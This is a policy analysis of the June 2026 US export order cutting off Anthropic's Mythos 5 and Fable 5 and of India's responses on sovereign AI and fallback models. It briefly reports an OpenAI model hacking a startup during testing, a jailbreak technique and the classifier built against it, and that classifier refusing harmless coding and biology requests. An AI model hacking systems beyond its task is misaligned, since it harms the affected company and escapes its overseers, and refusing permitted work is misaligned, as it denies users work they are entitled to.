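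Some observers suspected that the order reflected a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Two weeks later, however, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Hostility towards Anthropic may have affected how harshly officials acted, but they were evidently worried about more than one company.

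### From partial release to withdrawal

After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter, dated 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100, all American, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

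The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for a few days Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was back in use while the safer public version remained unavailable. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since they could vet 100 organisations but not the general public. It also meant that a foreigner working for an approved American company could use Mythos 5 while an allied government could not.

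On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). After that, neither model needed an export licence for any country or user. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited somewhat longer.

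| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public worldwide | The approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters on 30 June that, as conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to tell it about any malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". The second ground is so vague that he could bring the requirement back even if Anthropic kept every commitment.

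Anthropic's public commitments were more detailed. It promised to give designated government partners access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, before a broad release. It also promised to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, assign staff and compute to joint research with the government, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which would give officials a firmer basis for judging future cases.

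Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, and Anthropic's system passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) describes user complaints that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. A foreign company that had tested its software on the June version could not keep that version and had to accept changes that Anthropic had worked out with the US government.

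Mythos 5 returned more slowly. The law no longer restricted it, but Anthropic at first restored it only to the American organisations approved on 26 June, and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other American and international partners. Foreign organisations, including those in India that wanted the model, therefore still depended on talks between Anthropic and the US government even after the export controls ended. The European Union had also had to negotiate for access. It received an offer in early June after weeks of talks and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Semafor reports that US officials had also objected to one Mythos partner, apparently a telecommunications company from South Korea, a US ally, because they thought it too closely linked to China.

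### The chance of another cut-off

The US government can issue such an order again. Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in President Trump's executive order of 2 June. That order asks developers to offer the government advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The process is formally voluntary, but after the June restriction a company would take a risk by ignoring it. Congress might add a firmer power. In July two members of the House, one from each party, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" after an OpenAI model hacked a startup during testing, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports.

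The June order showed that a decision in Washington can cut Indian users off from an American model overnight, without warning and without any quarrel between the two countries. It is poor evidence that the United States would single India out, because Indians lost Fable 5 under an order that covered all foreigners, and the stated worry was about China and Russia. Using AI as leverage against India, for example in a trade dispute, would be a separate decision with its own diplomatic consequences.

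The cut-off lasted less than three weeks and affected only the two newest models, so a company content with Opus 4.8 lost nothing. The government also did not try to disable model weights that people had already downloaded. A cut-off that lasted a year, or covered all of Anthropic's models or every American provider at once, would do far more damage, but the June order gives little basis for estimating how likely such a cut-off is.

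A government can also keep foreigners from using a new model without issuing an export order. OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Such a restriction would not cut Indian companies off from a service they already used, but they would fall behind any American competitor on the list of partners.

The June order may have been lifted sooner because it also affected American companies. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so American companies lost Fable 5 too and had a reason to want the order lifted. Rozenshtein pointed out that a long ban might also have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Those pressures would weaken if AI companies learned to check nationality, and Greenberg Traurig was already advising its clients to consider whether they needed such controls. Anthropic could then obey a similar order by cutting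 off an Indian bank without affecting American customers, and the restriction might last longer.

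## The first week in India: disruption and competing proposals

Few Indian companies probably depended on Fable 5 when Anthropic withdrew it, because Indian developers had been able to use it for only about three working days. *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, a Business Standard article republished by the Indian security company Indusface, reports that developers and companies in India had only recently begun experimenting with the model.

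Ashish Tandon, Indusface's chief executive, described much worse disruption, telling the broadcaster NDTV that Indian businesses had suffered "an operational shock, not a policy abstraction". The quote appears in Quick Heal's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, a copy of NDTV's report. But neither article names an Indian company whose product stopped working. Tandon also claimed that hundreds of millions of people had already used the model and run it in production, which isn't credible three days after launch. The number probably comes from Anthropic's statement that it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, which would include everyone who could have tried it.

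Other experts saw little immediate damage. ChinaTechNews' *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI* (2026), which summarises an Indian newspaper report of 13 June, reported "no direct impact yet". A brokerage analyst told Business Today (2026) that current projects were unlikely to suffer, since most companies were still moving from pilots to production. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online, so users who lost Fable 5 on Saturday could easily return to what they had been using the Monday before.

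India may have lost more in cybersecurity. According to The Wire, India was reported days before the order to be among a "select group of countries" with access to Anthropic's cybersecurity model. It is unclear whether any Indian institution had started using it. Such a model might find flaws in the old, complicated software that Indian banks run. CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, had already advised organisations to patch critical flaws in internet-facing systems within 24 hours. Opus 4.8 was probably a weaker substitute for this work.

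The wider worry was how much Indians use AI. A report by ADP Research, published the day before the order, found that 41% of Indian workers used AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States. Sina's *美国AI禁令，震动印度* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, treats this as a sign of heavy dependence on foreign technology. The percentages are only indirect evidence of that dependence, since they don't show which models people used or how easily they could have switched.

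### Why IT services companies were exposed

India's IT services companies had recently tied much of their AI work to American models. TCS announced its partnership with Anthropic the day before the order. TCS planned to give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and to use it to build products for clients in finance, healthcare and the public sector, according to Indusface's *AI strategy should not be around single-model dependency*. Infosys had signed an agreement with Anthropic in February. HCLTech had been an OpenAI partner since June 2025, and Wipro and Tech Mahindra worked with OpenAI's models through Microsoft.

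Most of these companies had more than one supplier. TCS, for example, also had partnerships with OpenAI and the French company Mistral. This protected them from an order against Anthropic alone, but a broader US order could have applied to OpenAI and Microsoft too.

The nationality rule was a bigger problem for Indian IT companies than for most businesses, because most of their engineers are Indian citizens. If an American insurer had hired one of these companies to maintain its claims software with Fable 5, the order would have allowed the insurer's American employees to use the model but not the contractor's Indian engineers, whether they worked in India or the United States. The law firm Steptoe warned that global firms might have to decide who can use which tool by citizenship instead of by role, which an Indian IT company could hardly do.

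This gave American competitors no advantage in June, because Anthropic had switched the model off for them too. If Anthropic could have enforced the order person by person, a competitor with American staff could have offered clients a better tool. Pareekh Jain, the analyst who had warned about future chip supplies, told Business Today that losing access to advanced AI could damage India's reputation as a place for AI work. That would affect multinational companies' own offices in India as well as the IT services companies.

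Changing models partway through a project is also expensive. Satish Viswanathan, a former managing director at Accenture India, said companies might now have to test each use on several models, rewrite their prompts and rebuild the software that finds relevant documents for the models. Iti Choudary of the research firm Everest Group predicted project delays and contract reviews for work that relied on Anthropic's most advanced models. Prashant Yadav of the consultancy Amrop India thought the vast majority of work didn't need the latest models. These comments, from interviews with the news site Moneycontrol, appear in HFS Research's *Anthropic pulling the plug will push Indian IT firms to adopt model-agnostic* (2026).

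Fable 5 also threatened these companies' income. On 11 June, Sumit Pokharna of Kotak Securities told Business Today (2026) that the model raised the risk of falling revenue for companies that maintain clients' applications, because AI could reduce the hours they bill. A long ban might therefore have eased some of the pressure on their prices, but only if their American competitors had also lost the model.

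### Calls for sovereign AI and a $5 billion fund

Tejasvi Surya, the MP for Bengaluru South and head of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party's youth wing, was one of the first politicians to respond. On 13 June he said that a country with India's strategic position and security problems had "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability", according to IANS's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026).

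The argument is strongest for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which can't accept even a three-week interruption whose timing a foreign government chooses. It is weaker for a software company that could switch to Opus 4.8 over the weekend. Surya also didn't say what India should build, what it would cost or when it would be ready. A data centre full of GPUs but with no model to run on them would not have kept anyone working on 13 June, so the proposal can't be tested until someone specifies it.

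T.V. Mohandas Pai, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, now chairs the investment firm Aarin Capital. He called India "way behind" on AI and asked for ₹50,000 crore (about $5.4 billion) a year for AI and other advanced technology, according to Inshorts' *India way behind on AI, needs ₹50,000 cr/yr fund*. Pai also wanted a guarantee fund of ₹2,00,000 crore (about $21.5 billion) for cloud services, hardware and chips. With a guarantee, the government repays lenders if a borrower defaults, so it would presumably spend much less than the full amount.

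The annual fund alone would be nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year outlay and 50 times its budget for 2026–27. Pai justified the proposal by saying that the government's existing programmes were too slow and too small to have much effect. Sina adds that some industry experts agreed the programmes were too small and thought they had probably come too late. These experts thought India's main obstacles were limited access to compute and a lack of investors willing to fund advanced technology.

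Pai was right that the programmes were slow, since the IndiaAI Mission and the larger research and innovation scheme had both spent far less than their budgets. But that record is also an objection to the fund, because approving more money won't fix the government's failure to spend what it already had. Tandon suggested that the state supply compute, energy, talent and data, and leave investment decisions to people who understand the risks. That might be faster, but it would also put public money in the hands of private investors, possibly including firms like Pai's.

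The fund would also face a shortage of people. Tandon called India's pool of AI talent one of the deepest in the world, and said many of them were already building frontier models inside global companies. But India can't count on engineers who work for Google or Anthropic in California. The order might encourage some of them to return, since it barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the company's newest models. Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's chief executive, thought people might increasingly see AI professionals as aligned more with their countries than with their companies. In the first week, it was much too early to know whether any would return.

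A fund announced after the order could not have helped anyone on 13 June. One started several years earlier would have kept users working if it had paid for a good model running on Indian machines, but not if the money had gone into a chip factory that was still under construction.

### Using smaller and open-weight models

Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, used language as strong as Surya's but proposed something far cheaper. "Globalization is dead and Bharat must find her own way ahead", he wrote on X, using the Hindi name for India. He asked the government to ensure that organisations in India adopt smaller models, including Indian and Chinese open-source ones, and called for more research in India. *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI* (Bhushan, 2026) quotes the post at length.

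Vembu did not want India to try to match the biggest American companies. He said entering that competition would cost more than $100 billion, and that US restrictions might prevent India from buying enough GPUs even if it had the money. He also did not want the government to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI, because he thought the money had "far better uses". Zoho was developing its own models, so Vembu stood to gain if Indian organisations preferred smaller domestic ones. But he advised using Chinese models as well, which makes his position look less self-serving.

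The $100 billion figure is rough, and seems closer to the total investment of a leading AI company than to the cost of training one good model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under US chip restrictions, estimated that it was only three to six months behind the frontier. But India couldn't simply copy DeepSeek, because China has its own chips and software, as Neil Shah of Counterpoint pointed out (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Vembu's conclusion would hold even if the estimate were much lower, given how little Waslekar and colleagues thought India could raise.

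The business executive Ravi Venkatesan made a practical case for open-weight models in the newspaper Mint, one that did not depend on Vembu's nationalism. In *US curbs on Anthropic's hot AI models are a wake-up call*, Venkatesan (2026) wrote that Indian companies had assumed serious AI required the most powerful frontier models, but that open-source alternatives "could serve most purposes".

These alternatives were also much cheaper. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. A million output tokens cost $50 with Fable 5 and $3.48 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with input charged separately.

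However, $3.48 appears to be the price of using V4 Pro on somebody else's machines. If the company bought access directly from DeepSeek, an American order wouldn't cut it off, but it would depend on a Chinese provider and the Chinese government. To avoid both risks, the company would have to download the model and run it on GPUs rented or bought in India, and the cost would depend heavily on how much it used them. Some clients might also refuse to let a Chinese model handle their code or data.

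Gordon estimated that DeepSeek's V4 performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. This was good enough for much work, but Opus 4.8 was still available on 13 June, and a developer who had just lost Fable 5 would probably have got better results from it than from DeepSeek. An open-weight model would have mattered much more if the US had cut off all of Anthropic's models, or those of every American company. A company that had already installed an open-weight model could then have kept working while the others competed for GPUs.

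Several experts therefore advised companies to prepare a fallback without giving up American models. Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs the software company AppSquadz, recommended an "abstraction layer", software that sits between an application and the AI model and lets engineers change the model without rewriting the application. He also wanted companies to list every process that depended on AI and keep relationships with several suppliers. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told Business Today that India should make its AI work portable, set up fallbacks for critical systems, and secure audit and exit rights in its contracts.

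This was the week's most useful advice for an ordinary company, and it didn't require a national programme. A company that had already tested a fallback could have switched to it on Saturday morning and had its staff working normally on Monday. But an abstraction layer doesn't make two models equally good. A bank that switched its fraud checks to a weaker model might keep the system running but miss more fraud, so it would need to compare the two models before an emergency.

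### Sarvam's case for training models in India

Sarvam had the most to gain from the order, and its founders argued for training models in India. Vivek Raghavan called for investment in domestic models, compute and talent in Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026). His co-founder Kumar warned companies not to "confuse access with ownership". He argued that a company is vulnerable if outsiders control the technology that sets it apart, and that countries and companies should be able to "use and improve AI systems within their own perimeters".

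On 15 June, HCLTech announced that it would invest $150 million in Sarvam. The investment was half of a $300 million funding round that valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion, and it gave HCLTech a 10.46% stake. Business Today described it as the first time a major Indian IT services company had bought into an Indian sovereign AI venture.

The companies had almost certainly negotiated most of the deal before the cut-off, though the timing made it look like a response. When Outlook Business reported on the American order, it already described Sarvam as in advanced talks with HCLTech as the likely lead investor. HCLTech also remained a partner of OpenAI, so it was adding an Indian supplier without giving up its American one.

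Sarvam's models could have kept some Indian users working on 13 June, such as a company that used one on servers in India to answer customers in Tamil or Hindi. But a programmer who needed Fable 5's coding ability would have found no Indian equivalent, since India had no model comparable to the best American or Chinese ones. Sarvam's $300 million was 0.3% of what Vembu thought it would cost to compete at the frontier. It could pay for better models for Indian languages and particular industries, which is a more realistic goal than replacing Fable 5.

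Sarvam's dependence on Nvidia's chips and software would not have mattered on 13 June, but it was a long-term weakness. Gogia acknowledged this but thought countries usually start developing a technology by building on the best available tools. That is a fair defence of Sarvam's approach, although it does not establish when India could do without those tools.

The order also revived the argument over Nandan Nilekani's advice not to build "one more LLM", and social media users criticized him for it that week. N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of TCS, had also argued that practical uses could create more value than a race to build the largest models. The order exposed the danger of building applications that work with only one foreign model, but it did not prove either man wrong, since a company can apply AI with a downloaded model.

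## The government's plan and Abhay Karandikar's call for self-reliance, June 2026

Around 15 June, The Economic Times, an Indian business newspaper, reported that the government had started work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under Indian control. The aim was to limit the harm if a foreign government restricted access to advanced technology again. The newspaper cited an unnamed source. Other outlets then repeated the story without adding evidence.

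According to a retelling in The Free Press Journal, the government had asked NITI Aayog to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend ways to close them. The government would then use the recommendations to expand the IndiaAI Mission or start a new programme. It wanted India to be able to develop and deploy AI with its own infrastructure and workforce. It would also seek more data centres in India during the Mission's next phase so that processing stayed in the country.

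This was an outline, with no published budget or deadline, and it did not name the services India most needed to protect. But in November, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to put Indian models first.

As of early December 2026, NITI Aayog does not appear to have published the terms of reference for its study or any findings, so it is unclear whether the government asked it to examine chips, models, cloud contracts or all three. Its website carries opinion articles such as "Mythos wake-up call: Questions India must answer", but these are not official recommendations.

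The closest thing to a published result is a framework for data centres that NITI Aayog released in October. It helps state governments assess proposals, find gaps in infrastructure and tie incentives to results such as skills and sustainable use of resources, according to webindia123's *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework* (2026). Rediff's *Why NITI Aayog Wants Data Centres Treated As Strategic Infrastructure* (2026) reports that NITI Aayog also wants common standards and central guidance for the states. Hindustan Times' *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework, asks states to ensure sustainability* (2026) also mentions a single online system for approvals. The framework overlaps with the data-centre part of the plan reported in June, but no public source connects the two. A state could also follow the framework closely and still have data centres filled with American companies'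 servers.

The June report that the government gave NITI Aayog a specific task is still plausible, but it depends on an unnamed source. Three days after the report, a member of NITI Aayog publicly called for self-reliance, and on 11 July the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would add computing capacity for AI (Times of Oman, *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*, 2026). Both statements fit the direction of the strategy, but neither confirms that NITI Aayog was given the task.

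### How much of the plan was new

Much of what the source described had begun before the US order. NITI Aayog had been encouraging states to attract AI data centres since at least May 2025, when it held a workshop for ten states with the consultancy Deloitte. At the workshop, NITI Aayog launched a report on speeding up investment in AI infrastructure, according to Construction World's *NITI Tech Hub Holds Workshop on Boosting AI Datacentre Investment*. The public GPU pool was also growing. Before the order, the trade publication Elets eGov reported plans to add 20,000 to 25,000 GPUs soon and to reach 100,000 within a year.

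The order gave India a different reason for doing these things. The government's earlier papers had mostly treated AI as a source of growth. NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025; "Viksit Bharat" is Hindi for "developed India") is a roadmap for raising economic growth by getting industries to adopt AI. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter in the government's annual Economic Survey of January 2026, argued that "pursuing scale for its own sake is neither efficient nor necessary". It favoured many projects suited to particular sectors because India was short of capital, compute and energy.

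A fallback for critical services would fit that advice because it could be quite small, but an attempt to develop every important kind of AI independently would not. The Economic Times' source apparently did not say which of these the government had in mind, and the second would cost far more.

Some later articles added details missing from the original story. Communications Today's *India is recasting its IndiaAI Mission for telecom and digital infrastructure*, published on 18 June, described a review of the Mission that might give telecoms companies priority access to public compute and produce models trained on Indian network traffic. It named no official or document, so its account is best read as a guess about what the telecoms industry might get. It does make a reasonable point that a network relying on AI to reroute traffic and repair faults could cope with losing its model much less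 easily than an office could.

### From recommendation to funded programme

No ministry has to accept NITI Aayog's recommendations. To fund them, a ministry, probably MeitY, must turn them into a proposal with a cost. The Finance Ministry's Expenditure Finance Committee examines the proposal and, if it agrees, sends it to the Cabinet. Even after the Cabinet approves a total, the programme gets its money through the annual budgets.

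Even a programme that NITI Aayog runs itself needs Cabinet approval. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves continuation of the Atal Innovation Mission* reports that the Cabinet gave the mission ₹2,750 crore (about $296 million) to March 2028.

The government's February Budget announced a second phase of the India Semiconductor Mission, which supports chip manufacturing and design, according to The Pioneer's *Finance Ministry panel clears Rs 1.25 lakh cr outlay for ISM 2.0* (2026). IANS's *₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026) reported on 30 June that the finance committee had cleared 1.25 trillion rupees (about $13.4 billion) for it. The Cabinet approved 1.27 trillion rupees on 15 July, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026).

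That took five and a half months for a programme that already had a ministry's backing, a first phase to build on and a place in the Budget speech. In mid-June the AI strategy had none of these. The government had only asked for advice, so no ministry had a recommendation to cost yet. If NITI Aayog had taken three months and the remaining steps had gone as fast as they did for chips, the Cabinet would have approved the result around the beginning of March 2027.

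It could also take much longer. The Free Press Journal credits NITI Aayog with the idea for the IndiaAI Mission. NITI Aayog asked for shared computing facilities in its 2018 discussion paper, but the Cabinet did not approve the Mission until March 2024.

Widening the Mission would probably be quicker than starting a new programme, because MeitY already has a panel of GPU suppliers, negotiated prices and a large part of the approved money unspent. But a wider Mission would keep the slow approvals that may have left its GPUs idle, and its rules suit startups and researchers with a project to propose. A new programme could better serve a user such as a hospital network that needs a backup model within hours of a cut-off, though officials would have to set it up from scratch.

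The recommendations would also involve several ministries, because different ones handle chips, electricity and telecoms. The government already had an inter-ministerial body for AI, the AI Governance and Economic Group. Angel One's *Centre Sets Up AI Governance and Economic Group for National AI Strategy* says the group coordinates AI policy across ministries and regulators, and a committee of experts advises it. Most of its listed duties concern regulation and risk, which may be why the government took the infrastructure question to NITI Aayog. It is unclear which of the two would settle a disagreement between, say, the power ministry and MeitY over who pays for a data centre's electricity supply.

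### Karandikar's remarks

Abhay Karandikar, a professor and one of NITI Aayog's seven members, told the news agency Press Trust of India (PTI) on 18 June that Anthropic's withdrawal of its models "only reinforces that India will have to become self-reliant in technology development". His wording presented the order as support for an existing policy. PTI's story does not mention the study that the government had reportedly given NITI Aayog.

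Singh (2026) reports the rest of the interview in *NITI Aayog Urges India's AI Self-Reliance After US Export Controls*. Karandikar conceded that "maybe" India was lagging in local AI infrastructure and hardware. "We do not have semiconductor chips or platforms", he said, though he thought the country was catching up. He did not explain what he meant by platforms, which could be cloud services or the programming tools that tie developers to Nvidia's chips.

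The admission is more useful than the usual official talk of self-reliance because it identifies the layer where India is weakest. That weakness had already made India vulnerable to American policy. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) reports that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework put India in the second tier for access to advanced AI hardware. The Trump administration withdrew the framework, but if it had stayed in force, India would have had no chips of its own to use.

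Whether India is catching up depends on the kind of chip. The Pioneer counted 12 approved manufacturing projects at the start of July. Nine were for packaging, where factories enclose and connect finished chips, and only one was an ordinary chip fabrication plant. These projects may give India a semiconductor industry, but they are unlikely to replace Nvidia's GPUs soon.

Karandikar thought one of India's biggest advantages was its ability to deploy AI infrastructure at scale. He also admitted that India lags in AI infrastructure, so he seems to have meant services that reach very large numbers of people. He said the government was developing applications for health, agriculture and education, and that NITI Aayog was looking for ways to use AI in services for citizens. He also pointed to India's lead in digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems that governments and companies can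 build on, such as the Aadhaar identity scheme.

India's record with Aadhaar makes the claim credible. But the larger the services, the more harm a cut-off would do if they run on an American API. In the remarks PTI published, Karandikar did not say whether he wanted the services to use American APIs or models running on Indian machines.

In *The fable lesson*, a newspaper column published five days later, Rohit Yadav (2026) argued that scale protects India in another way. India is the largest market for AI users and developers outside the United States and China, so American AI companies have too much to lose by ignoring it. Yadav wanted India to use that leverage rather than spend money trying to match frontier models, because it lacks the compute and a domestic chip industry.

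The argument works better against companies than against governments. Anthropic wanted to keep serving India in June, and the Commerce Department stopped it. American companies might lobby against the next order to protect their access to a big market, but an official worried about Chinese military intelligence may not care much about their sales in India.

Karandikar also said the IndiaAI Mission had supported at least 12 startups building foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Two days earlier, Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* (2026) had linked this support to the Fable 5 ban. Some of the support predated the ban, since the Mission was already subsidising Sarvam's compute in February. By August the official count was 20 proposals, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight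 for small language models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Karandikar's figure may refer to the 12 large models.

The number of projects is weak evidence that any of them could substitute for Fable 5, and Karandikar did not claim that they could. He said the Mission had done a lot in the past year, but that "maybe more needs to be done" because the technology was moving fast. He proposed no budget, programme or date, and as a member of an advisory body he could not have committed the government to one.

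### Which parts would have helped in June

Karandikar focused on hardware and uses of AI, while the reported strategy also covered where processing happens and who can develop models. These measures protect against different risks, and some would not have helped an Indian company that lost Fable 5.

| Measure | Main risk it addresses | Would it have kept a Fable 5 user working on 13 June? |
|---|---|---|
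| NITI Aayog's study of gaps | Officials not knowing which services depend on foreign suppliers | No, but it could show where India needs fallbacks |
| More data centres in India | Data leaving the country, or too little local compute | Only with a usable model already installed |
| Running AI on Indian infrastructure | A foreign provider withdrawing its service | Yes, with a different and probably weaker model |
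| Developing AI in India | Foreign developers no longer releasing good models | Only if a suitable Indian model already existed |
| Making chips in India | Losing future supplies of GPUs | No |

Keeping data in India is a reasonable aim because it helps Indian regulators inspect how companies handle medical or financial records and makes those records harder for foreign courts to reach. But the June order had nothing to do with where the data was. Anthropic's later use of Amazon's data centres in India could meet the strategy's aim of local processing without reducing dependence on Anthropic.

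India may not be short of data centres. *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, an October report by the American research firm Rhodium Group, found that India was building AI compute faster than it could use it. Domestic capacity was badly underused despite subsidised prices. Extra data centres would help if every Indian user suddenly wanted to move to local machines, but those users would first need a model that worked with their software.

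During the June shutdown, some users changed models. Lakshmi T reports that the startup Lindy moved all of its Claude traffic to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that Chinese open-source models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Price also attracted users, so the cut-off may not explain the whole shift. Still, Lindy could move because a usable alternative already existed and its engineers knew how to switch.

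The ability to run AI on Indian infrastructure with an Indian workforce is therefore the part of the strategy best suited to the June restriction. It doesn't require India to train a frontier model or make a GPU. Gogia told Business Today that "inference sovereignty", or control over running trained models, came first among India's needs.

A modest reserve of computing capacity would cost little compared with the proposals made that week. At the Mission's March 2026 price of ₹153 an hour, the government could reserve 800 H100s for a year for about ₹107 crore ($11.5 million), roughly a tenth of the Mission's budget for 2026–27. Those 100 machines of eight GPUs each could run many copies of a mid-sized open-weight model for essential public services. They could not serve the whole economy, and engineers would have to install the models and test them on real work before a cut-off. The reported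 strategy did not mention reserved capacity or tests of this kind.

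## US assurances and India's search for a fallback, late June and July 2026

India still lacked Mythos 5, the model it most wanted for finding flaws in its critical software. In late June and July, the IT ministry tried to negotiate access to it and other American models, while its engineers began testing code with the models they already had. S. Krishnan, the ministry's Secretary and most senior civil servant, spoke for both efforts.

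### What Washington promised

Krishnan led India's delegation to a summit in Washington in the last week of June. He raised India's worry that the US government could turn off a model that people abroad depend on, a power the press called an AI "kill switch". ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that India wanted reliable, long-term access before it built models like Claude into its digital infrastructure. "We can't have abrupt cut-offs", Krishnan told ANI.

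On 25 June, Krishnan said US officials had mentioned that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). He called this an "understanding" and added, "I think that was an assurance". He and a foreign ministry official had met Jacob Helberg, a US Under Secretary of State, the day before, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*.

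The assurance was apparently oral. Neither government seems to have published a text, and no US official appears to have confirmed the promise publicly. The US acknowledged talks with India about releasing Anthropic's models, but called them a "sensitive national security" matter, according to webindia123's *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout* (2026). Helberg spoke of a "measured approach" in Times of Oman's *US pursuing measured approach on Anthropic AI models, in talks with India* (2026). ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026) describes this as a gradual release to trusted partners, which is weaker than a promise never to withdraw a model.

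Even if US officials said exactly what Krishnan reported, the words "once it is provided" limit the promise. It would cover Fable 5, which Indians were using before the order, but not a new model that the US withheld from India from the start. Krishnan said the Americans were considering an internal review of models before release. Such a review could make the promise easier to keep, since officials who had already examined a model would have less reason to recall it. But India could then fall behind without losing access to any model it already had, as it might have during the limited launch of GPT-5.6.

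How reliable the promise is also depends on who made it, and Krishnan did not name the official. Helberg works for the State Department, but the June order came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. When Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the order, he announced no exception for India.

The assurance still had some diplomatic value, because Indian officials could hold Washington to it in a future dispute. But it would be a poor reason for a bank to run its fraud checks on an American model with no backup.

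Krishnan did not treat it as sufficient either. He told reporters in the same conversation that India needed at least three or four trusted sources for various technologies. By September he was proposing a strategy of "Mutually Assured Disruption" to make India less vulnerable to technology denial while keeping its access to foreign technology, according to IANS's *India needs ‘mutually assured disruption’ strategy to counter tech denial* (2026). The phrase, a play on the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, implies that India should supply something other countries rely on, so that cutting India off would hurt them too.

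### What Pax Silica commits its members to

The Washington summit was a meeting of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries cooperating on supply chains for chips and AI. The group aims to reduce its members' dependence on China, which dominates the supply of critical minerals and rare earths. Pax Silica held its first summit in December 2025.

The US ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced in January that India would be invited, and Krishnan took this as a sign of trust, NDTV reported. India signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 20 February, during the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. Speakers at the summit presented the agreement as more than a paper document, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote Adresses at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

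Pax Silica membership does not appear to oblige anyone to supply an AI model. Bhandari (2026) describes the declaration as "seemingly focused on semiconductors" in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, a Carnegie India commentary. Officials told the news agency PTI that it was a pact for economic and military security and "not a trade agreement". The June order is better evidence, because the licence requirement applied to India as it did to every other country, even though India had been a member for almost four months when Lutnick sent his letter.

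The June summit also produced the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, which Helberg said 35 countries had signed. *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026) reports that the signatories said they would work together on investment in data centres, wider access to compute and "innovation in trusted AI models". They also backed light, "pro-growth" regulation, which suited India, since Krishnan said in Washington that it was not yet time to regulate AI. A government could refuse to share a particular model without contradicting any of these shared aims, and the statement's emphasis on "trusted" AI may even help it justify a refusal.

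Pax Silica did give India a way to complain. Krishnan met the official in charge of the initiative 12 days after the cut-off. An Indian company with a suspended account would have been very unlikely to get such a meeting.

### Why India wanted Mythos 5

Mythos 5 has lighter safeguards than Fable 5, so it can search for serious flaws that Fable 5 would refuse to help find. Krishnan said Mythos had proved able to find weaknesses that had remained in widely used software because they seemed unimportant, cost too much to fix or had gone unnoticed. A government that depends on such software has to find these flaws before attackers do.

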